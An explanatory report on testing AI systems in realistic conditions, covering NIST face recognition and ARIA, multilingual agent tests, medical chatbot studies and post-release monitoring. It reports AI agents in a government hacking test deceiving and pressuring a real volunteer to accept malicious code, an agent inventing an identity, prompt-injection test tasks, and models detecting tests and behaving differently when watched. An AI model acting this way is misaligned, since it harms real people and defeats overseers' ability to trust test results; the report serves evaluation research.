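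Capability test results also carry over from one product to another better than reliability test results do. If a model can plan a cyberattack, many products built on it may pose the same danger unless their developers add safeguards. Reliability depends on each product's tools, data and users, so an institute would have to test each product separately. If a careful field study cost $500,000 (an invented figure), CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 20 a year. At that rate, testing the 903 medical devices that Windecker and colleagues reviewed would take about 45 years.

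This is a strong argument against asking the institutes to test every product, but a weaker one for leaving out everyday performance, because sector regulators do not cover everything. People ask general chatbots about medicines, debts and legal disputes, yet a chatbot sold as a general assistant usually does not go through the review that a specialised medical product would. The institute may have tested the same model's knowledge of viruses without checking whether its advice gets worse for older users or in Welsh. Complaints may not reveal this, since users often cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Even hospitals, which are far better placed than most people to check an AI system, adopted Epic's first sepsis model without an independent evaluation.

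The Associated Press compares AI with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards, so buyers can compare models without trusting the manufacturers. AI has no equivalent, but an institute could test a sample of widely used systems on ordinary tasks with different groups of users. The sample would miss most local failures but could reveal large weaknesses that many products share.

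### Independent and accredited evaluators

Testing could also expand if private or semi-public organisations did more of it. Developers already hire outside testers, but *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests by the developers or by companies they choose. An evaluator that depends on developers for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. The paper proposes an independent clearinghouse to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

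In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that the NSA should not both set the threshold for dangerous models and decide which models are above it, because nobody outside the agency would catch its mistakes. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. They have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict work for other clients, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. Adding one would make the cyber assessments more credible, but would not extend them to ordinary use.

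The administration has chosen a lighter approach. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. These commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. The clearinghouse's main concern also remains unresolved because each company hires its own auditor.

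The EU's code of practice expects developers of the most capable models to use independent external evaluators in many cases, though mainly for systemic risks. Evaluators could also be accredited to test everyday performance if someone specified which users, tasks and conditions to cover. Without that specification, an accredited evaluator could test a chatbot only on questions in fluent English and accurately report an excellent score, but the buyer wouldn't learn how it handles customers who don't write fluent English.

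Congress is considering compulsory testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models.

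## How do governments reproduce real conditions in a test?

A government can make a test more realistic by using data from real operations, by letting ordinary people do the testing, or by testing a whole product instead of its model alone. NIST, the American standards agency, has tested face recognition on such operational data for more than twenty years.

### Face recognition and undisclosed photographs

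Companies send NIST their finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and so cannot train on. Many of these photographs come from other agencies' daily work, such as visa applications, police mugshots and webcam pictures from border crossings. The border pictures have poor light and awkward angles that studio photographs don't have.

The software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. A false match occurs when it matches photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

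In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST's Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. At the upper end of that range, an airport threshold that gives one false match per 100,000 comparisons of white travellers would give one per 1,000 for Asian or African American travellers. Several algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters.

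Image quality affected which groups had more false non-matches. In good mugshots, Black Americans had among the lowest rates, but in the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A border agency that tested its software only on mugshots would have been wrong about which travellers it would fail to recognise.

When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST drew masks digitally onto its border photographs. The best existing algorithms missed about 5% of genuine matches, up from about 0.3% without masks, and many otherwise competent ones missed 20% to 50%. By the end of the year, the best algorithms made errors on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces. The Department of Homeland Security tested real masks that autumn by having volunteers walk up to cameras. The median combination of camera and software identified 93% of people without masks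 and 77% of people with them.

These results are now old, and the software has improved. NIST still runs the tests and publishes error rates by demographic group. The tests measure only the software, but an airport's results also depend on its cameras, its lighting and what officers do when the software finds no match.

### ARIA: one application, three kinds of test

A chatbot is harder to test this way because its input depends on what the user wants and on the chatbot's last reply. NIST argued in its 2024 plan for the ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) that testing models in isolation from real contexts makes failures in use hard to anticipate. ARIA therefore observes people using an application. Five organisations submitted seven applications for its pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

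The pilot used three harmless tasks as stand-ins for more serious risks.

| Task | What the user wants | What the task stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Information about a series without its plot twists | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Recipes that fit a diet or preference | Risks of personalisation, such as harmful bias |
| Pathfinder | Help with planning a trip | False statements made with confidence |

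Testers can try hard to make an application reveal the end of a television series without hurting anyone. But an application that keeps the ending secret might still reveal a customer's address, and the pilot did not check whether results on a harmless substitute predict results on the real risk.

Each application went through three levels of testing. The first used a total of 16 fixed prompts. For the meal planner, NIST asked how to make hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then changed the requirements, such as asking for a meal for a vegetarian, for eight people, for someone with nut allergies or for under $50, or specifying "the more raw, the better". In the second level, red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Withholding permitted information also counted as a violation,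 so an application could not pass by refusing everything. In the third, field testing, people planned their own meals and trips, or asked about series they chose, until they felt they had what they needed.

Seven annotators assessed 508 of the resulting dialogues, and the human testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a "contextual robustness" index. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* defines contextual robustness as a system's ability to keep working and meet users' expectations in a variety of real-world contexts. The index runs from 0 to 10, and despite its name, a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, each on a different task.

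| | Travel application | TV application | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked much riskier on fixed prompts than in the field, while the travel application looked safer. A buyer who saw only the fixed-prompt results would have misjudged the risk of both.

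Differences between the fixed prompts and what users asked are a likelier explanation for the gaps than differences in scoring. Few people planning dinner change their requirements seven times in a row, and the fixed travel questions were all about one trip to Baltimore, a large city that probably appeared often in the training data of the application's model. Scoring could explain part of the difference, because the field score includes users' opinions and some extra questions for annotators. But the gaps remain when the scores are averaged over only the five annotator questions common to both levels. The meal planner then scores 6.30 on fixed prompts and 2.84 in the field, and the travel application scores 0.72 and 2.13.

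The overall score equals the worst of the three levels in every case. This is cautious, but it means the meal planner's 6.30 is based on eight prompts. The result also depends on how the index combines answers. In the field test of the TV application, users' answers to five questions scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0. The published user score is the median, 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would lower the field score from 4.29 to about 3.46 and make red teaming the worst level.

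The annotators also had trouble agreeing. They answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times when asked whether an application had broken one of its rules. A second, calibrated set of judgements had 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers. "Yes" made up 29% of the yes-or-no answers in the first set and 18% in the second, although the two sets may not cover the same dialogues. One annotator question about content quality gave all three applications a field score of almost exactly 7.4, so it did not distinguish them.

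NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because both the application and the task differ between columns. The published scores also have no margins of error. NIST plans to add them, consider giving some questions more weight, and choose questions with the final measure in mind. In the pilot, it matched questions to the measure only after testing.

NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification. It is better understood as research into methods that others might use. In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual is a step towards evaluations that a hospital or a bank could plan for itself. It is a planning guide and adds no scores to the three in the table.

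### The same test in ten languages

Most safety tests are in English, which most people don't speak natively. Several governments have shared the work of translating and checking tests through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the group, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes.

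Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report an exercise in which members tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language then checked them.

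On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. But when prompts tried to get around the safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than several other languages, trailing the best one by 8% for one model and 14% for the other. A company therefore can't predict how a model will perform in a new market by subtracting a fixed amount from its English result.

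Some failures had little to do with safeguards. In one ordinary reliability failure, a model was asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father. It produced an incomprehensible biography of a film star, switched to English and claimed that the actress Reese Witherspoon lives in Reykjavik. The failure was noticed only because someone who reads Telugu read the answer.

Translation alone did not make the tests realistic. Some prompts kept English names or referred to Japanese celebrities whom speakers of other languages would not ask about. The Canadian team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some requests meant to be malicious were not malicious in that legal and cultural setting. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, which makes them more realistic but harder to compare, because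 a Korean prompt and a French one may then differ in difficulty as well as language.

### Agents with simulated tools

The network's next exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

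The tools were simulated, so an agent that "sent money" changed nothing outside the test. The testers could watch it commit fraud without harming anyone.

The larger model, whose parameters are secret, passed 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller open model passed 23%. Their combined pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the larger model did better in that language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

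An agent could fail a task without doing anything dangerous, by refusing an innocent request or being unable to use the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rates therefore reflect both safety and competence. A more capable agent might fail less often at innocent tasks and also succeed more often at harmful ones. Bad translation also made the results harder to interpret, because a tool could stop working if a name was translated in the task but not in the tool's code.

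Simulation also made the tests less realistic. Agents searching a simulated version of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used the real site's search commands, which the simulated tool did not support. Some agents noticed that the environment was not real. One agent invented an identity and used it to apply for a social security number, while advising people to use such simulations responsibly. There were at least seven such cases in English. It is unclear whether these agents would have refused if they had believed the application was real.

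### When the grader is also a model

Both exercises used AI models as graders, because people cannot read thousands of answers for every new model. In the first exercise, the grader disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The second exercise used two graders. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

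The graders were generally too lenient, though both were too strict in Mandarin. A grader that is more lenient in one language than another can make an agent appear safer in the language where it is more dangerous. Suppose an agent truly passes 46% of tasks in English and 40% in Telugu. If the grader wrongly passes a tenth of the failures in English, the measured pass rate is 46% + 0.1 × 54% ≈ 51%. If it wrongly passes three-tenths of the failures in Telugu, the measured pass rate is 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 58%.

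Distribution shift can affect a grader, as it can any other model. In the agent exercise, testers used one grader in nine languages, although its developer supports only English. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human judgement is an imperfect standard too. Annotators disagreed about whether it is safe to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and in the first exercise some changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

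Some grading errors are avoidable. The original instructions asked the graders to decide whether a task was malicious before judging the agent's behaviour, and the graders classified a transfer from stolen accounts as innocent. The testers already knew which tasks were malicious, so the French team wrote a version of the instructions that left this question out. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) introduces guidance that the network has since written on automated grading.

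### Testing the whole system

According to AISI, members of the network agreed at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 that evaluators should test systems as well as models, but had not settled how. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) addresses this question, mainly for testers who examine one product in one setting. It recommends that they access the product as its users do, with the same tools, filters and stored conversation history, and that their test cases resemble the product's actual work. For software that writes medical notes, this means summaries of real consultations rather than multiple-choice questions about medicine.

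Suppose an airline's chatbot looks up the refund policy before answering. It finds the right page 90% of the time, and when it does, the model answers correctly 95% of the time, so about 86% of customers get a correct answer based on the right page. The airline then reorganises its website, and the chatbot finds the right page only 70% of the time. The share of customers who get a correct answer based on the right page falls to about 67%, but a test of the model alone would still show 95%. Singapore AISI therefore recommends testing the parts separately when a whole system does badly, to find out which one to fix.

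Few products have an agreed pass mark. The guidance suggests comparing a product with its previous version, with people who do the same job or with similar products. It also suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however well the product performs on average, which for the airline might include inventing a refund policy.

Singapore tried this approach on real products in its 2025 Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations with specialist testers. Testers often lacked suitable test data, so they had to create it with help from people who knew the work. They also found it useful to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final output. Singapore has continued the work in its Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

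The more closely a test fits one product, the less its results apply to others. Singapore AISI lists this as an open problem, noting that results depend so much on context that they are difficult to compare across deployments. NIST's face recognition tests do allow comparison, since they run every company's software on the same photographs.

NIST returned to that older approach in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only the programme provides (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Unreleased data matters more for language models than it did for face recognition, because published test questions easily leak into their training data. Keeping the data secret makes a test fair, but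 to make it realistic, the data must also resemble what a laboratory or an emergency service would give the model.

### When a test reaches the real world

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know what an attacker with internet access could do with the strongest models. For one test of hacking ability, it gave agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they also acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

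In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. A person reviewing the code refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These counts do not give a reliable failure rate for either model because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity, and some agents found and used what an earlier agent had left behind. The models were also set up differently from the public versions.

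The agents were trying to finish their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to finish within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because the institute had not thought this necessary. The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped every run within about an hour.

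Other testers had similar accidents. Scientific American reports that a Meta model got internet access by mistake during a test and exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the magazine that the incidents had different causes but that nobody had been monitoring the agents. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, called the British experiment "good science and reasonable practice" but thought it should have had purpose-built monitoring.

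AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work at the end of September. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test runs, and a review of how the institute designs its tests and test environments. Testers now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

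Tighter limits make the tests somewhat less like a real attack. An agent that can only download approved tools may fail at something an attacker's agent would manage, so the test could understate the danger. Testers can restore some of this realism with copies of websites and simulated people. They can then repeat a test exactly and see whether an agent tries to deceive someone, as long as it doesn't realise the people are simulated.

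They can't find out this way whether the deception would work on a real person. The reviewer who refused the malicious code provided some evidence, but had never agreed to take part in a government test.

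## Do test results predict performance in use?

A test's inputs can differ from those in real use, just as training data can. In NIST's ARIA pilot, for example, a meal planner scored much worse on fixed prompts than it did with ordinary users. Test results can also mislead because the questions were in the model's training data, because the model detects that it is being tested, or because the test includes only tasks that are easy to score.

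### What people do with a good model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues describe a randomised experiment from autumn 2024. They asked 1,298 British adults to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten written scenarios, name possible conditions, and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

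| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a chatbot. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and all of them were wrong more often than right.

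The middle row of the table shows that, on average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they had the whole scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important information in their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' answers were right. Participants therefore did little better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

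Medical exam questions would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 such questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their responses also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. The scenarios in which simulated patients had trouble naming conditions also differed from those in which people did. Governments that use simulated users to make tests safer or cheaper therefore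 need to check them against real users.

In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg called the comparison with the models alone "somewhat misleading" because people with expertise had probably written those queries. Her point is a good reason not to read the gap as a loss of medical knowledge. But a developer who publishes only the score on well-written scenarios misleads buyers in the same way. A better objection is that the participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to read the answer carefully.

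### Newer models and other users

The three models are now old. One of the researchers says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain, but the later evidence is more mixed.

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models in July 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their four scripted patients began with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it", and the danger emerged only later. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When one patient reported vomiting and possible food poisoning, no model first asked about long-term illnesses or medicines, and the patient turned out to be a diabetic who had skipped insulin.

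A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none. The models still did not reliably ask for the decisive facts, and the experiment involved no human users. But the result suggests that part of the problem comes from how a company sets up its product, which a test of the model alone would miss.

In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers tested a similar idea on people with real symptoms. The 13,917 participants described their own health problems to one of five versions of a Gemini-based assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information. A result counted as correct if the assistant's five suggestions included the diagnosis a doctor had given the participant. On average, the four versions that asked for more information were 28% more accurate than the user-led version,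 and each of the four was individually more accurate than it.

SymptomAI therefore suggests that a better interview can recover some of the information that Bean and colleagues' participants left out. It does not show whether a better interview would reduce the larger loss, between the model's suggestion and the person's decision, because Breda and colleagues measured the assistant's diagnoses and not what people did with them.

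Trained users can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. For one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know which details matter and can judge whether a suggestion fits.

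Experience does not guarantee a benefit, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an early trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors with AI help did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. A test of the model alone can therefore overestimate how well one group of users will do with it, yet be about right for another group.

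### Questions the model has seen before

Leaked test questions can make a worse model outscore a better one. Suppose a model can answer 70% of new questions, but a fifth of the test leaked into its training data and it has memorised those answers. It will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. A model trained on none of the test questions that can answer 74% of new questions will score only 74%.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured this effect by having people write about 1,200 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Barker and colleagues later altered. They checked that people found the old and new problems about equally hard, which matters because the new pictures in ImageNetV2 were somewhat harder than the originals. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems. Models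 that were better at reproducing the old problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had memorised some of them. The strongest models of the time lost little, so leaks had inflated some scores but did not explain most of the progress.

A test can also lose its value even if its questions don't leak. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that public rankings encourage developers to optimise models for the test at the expense of performance elsewhere. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warns in *Under the radar?* (2024) that developers can also pick the tests that suit their model. It suggests that governments keep some test questions confidential, as NIST does in its new evaluation programme. However, outsiders can't check whether confidential questions are fair or resemble real work.

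Testers can cause a similar problem. They try different prompts and tools to find out what a model can do at its best, and if they choose these using the same tasks that produce the final score, the score will be too high. Britain's AI Security Institute therefore keeps separate tasks for the two purposes, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

### Models that recognise a test

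Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured it using 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed a model each record and asked up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to get a practical task done or to measure the model's performance. Each answer v counts as 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use", and the score is the average over the K questions:

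P(eval) = (1/K) · Σₖ vₖ

The AUC for telling test records from real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models and was highest for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

A model cannot raise its AUC by labelling everything a test, and models often label real use that way. In another part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers were "test". Recognising 90% of tests therefore means little without the model's false-alarm rate.

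The result also depends on how researchers word the question. GPT-5.4 almost never said that tasks from two realistic benchmarks were meant to measure its performance, but it usually said that the same tasks came from a test. Using the same questions for every model lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08. The choice of real records also affects the result. All the models rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than sessions with other models, so a collection with many Claude sessions would probably make tests look easier to recognise.

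Researchers can measure whether a model recognises tests by asking it afterwards, or by counting how often it mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. The two measures can move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only these would have made the newer model seem less aware. Recognition has risen within each company's line of models, which suggests that the models released since will recognise tests at least as well.

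Recognising a test distorts its result only if the model then behaves differently. Let d be the share of tests in which a model suspects a test, and f the share of real conversations in which it does. Let t be how often it misbehaves when it suspects a test, and r how often when it does not. If nothing else differs between the test and real use, then

rate in use − rate in tests = [f·t + (1 − f)·r] − [d·t + (1 − d)·r] = (d − f)(r − t)

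The error is zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour. Two invented models show why detection alone is a poor guide:

| | Suspects a test, in tests | Suspects a test, in use | Misbehaves if it suspects a test | Misbehaves otherwise | Measured in tests | True rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 9% | 10% | 9.1% | 9.5% |
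| Model B | 45% | 5% | 1% | 10% | 6.0% | 9.6% |

Model A recognises twice as many tests, but its results are much more accurate than Model B's.

Evidence about r − t in real models is mixed. The strongest comes from experiments that change a model's internal signals. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to take harmful actions in tests built to tempt it. In similar experiments on other models, the effects varied in size and direction.

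*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that points to smaller effects. In one study, only five of 25 models showed a difference of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Another found that models that mentioned the test behaved much as they otherwise would. Other researchers have found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, but this is only a correlation. An openly harmful request may look like a test and be easy to refuse, so the model might have refused it even without suspecting a test.

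How much a model can gain from recognising a test also depends on the type of test. A model that recognises a mathematics exam still has to solve the problems, unless it can look up the answers. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited its knowledge that a web-search task was a test. But in a test of whether a model would commit fraud, good behaviour takes no extra skill, so a model that recognises the test can easily behave better than it would in use.

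Testers often can't tell whether a model's test results predict its performance in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. The evaluator had not shown that the results were wrong, but it could not rule this out.

One way to make tests more realistic is to take a real conversation, delete the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. The model then responds to messages that people really sent. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they had replaced several messages, so the method does not remove every difference between old conversations and new ones.

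### Tasks that are easy to score

Automatic scoring needs a clear right answer, which much real work lacks. In programming tests, an agent usually passes if its code passes a set of automatic checks, but a software team also cares whether other people can understand and maintain the code.

In 2025 METR, an American organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave 18 tasks from real open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' automatic checks 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use without further work. Common faults were missing documentation, too few tests and poor formatting.

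In 2026 METR asked people who maintain such projects to review code that newer agents had written for a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that had passed the benchmark. This probably overstates what a company would lose, because the agents could not respond to the reviewers' comments as a human programmer would.

METR also measured working time. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Benchmark scores had not predicted this slowdown. The result reflects the tools of that time. A follow-up with newer tools suggested a gain in speed, but METR could not measure it reliably, partly because many programmers no longer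 wanted to do tasks without AI.

### Controlled tests and studies in use

Schwartz and colleagues argue that benchmarks measure only first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate. Second-order effects are the results of people using the system, such as whether document summaries help an office work better or whether staff stop checking them. The researchers recommend red teaming to find possible failures and field testing to learn how often failures occur in regular use. They also want evaluators to ask the people a system affects what to measure.

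The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society in early 2024 and similarly concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real-world conditions. One reason is that small changes to a product can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. The Institute still wanted to keep controlled tests, and it recommended tests for specific uses, together with incident reports and monitoring after release.

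Britain's AI Security Institute writes in *Early lessons* that its automated tests do not mirror real-world usage and that nobody should draw strong conclusions from them alone. It uses them to decide where to look more closely. Automated tests take a few days, a standard evaluation with some human testing takes one to two weeks, and a study of how much a model helps people takes several weeks.

Unlike field studies, controlled tests let testers give every model the same tasks and compare the results with those of earlier models or human experts. Testers can also run them before release, which is essential where a single failure could be catastrophic. Field studies are slow, too. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in 2026, by which time developers had replaced all three models in the study.

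The argument for speed is weaker when the quick test measures the wrong thing. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It also notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

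Experiments can show whether a quick test can substitute for a slow one. The British institute lists this as an open question for its own three levels of testing. Answering it requires running both kinds of test on the same systems, as Bean and colleagues did with exam questions, simulated patients and real people. If the quick test ranks systems in the same order as the field study, evaluators can use it for later models and repeat the field study occasionally. In the medical experiment the two rankings differed, so a high exam score did not justify skipping the test with people.

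## How is a change in conditions noticed after release?

A hospital that monitors an AI system first needs a baseline, a record of how the system behaves while it is working well. Staff then track the system's inputs, its outputs and, where they can, the outcomes that show whether the outputs were right. They periodically test whether any of these differs from the baseline by more than chance would explain. If so, someone has to find the cause and decide what to do.

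For a model that checks X-rays for pneumonia, the inputs are the X-rays, the outputs are risk scores and the outcomes are the diagnoses doctors eventually reach. The hospital has the X-rays and scores within seconds, but the diagnoses can take days, and some patients never have one recorded.

### Comparing new data with old

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 X-rays in the baseline month and 130 of 1,000 this month. If the hospital pooled the 2,000 results and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 1,000, the groups would differ by 30 flags or more in about 4% of splits. A hospital that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would therefore raise the alarm. If the model had flagged 10 of 100 X-rays and then 13 of 100, the hospital would learn almost nothing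 from the test, because about two-thirds of random splits would show a difference at least that large.

Repeating the test makes a false alarm more likely. If conditions stay the same and each monthly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). A stricter limit prevents most false alarms, but the rise from 100 to 130 would then no longer count as a change.

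Monthly comparisons are also bad at catching slow change. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists a control chart called CUSUM (cumulative sum) among the methods researchers have proposed for clinical AI. It adds up small deviations:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is this week's figure, μ is the baseline and k is a small allowance for chance. If the model flagged 10% of X-rays at baseline and now flags 12% every week, an allowance of one percentage point means that S grows by one point a week. An alarm set at five points goes off in the fifth week, although no single week looked unusual.

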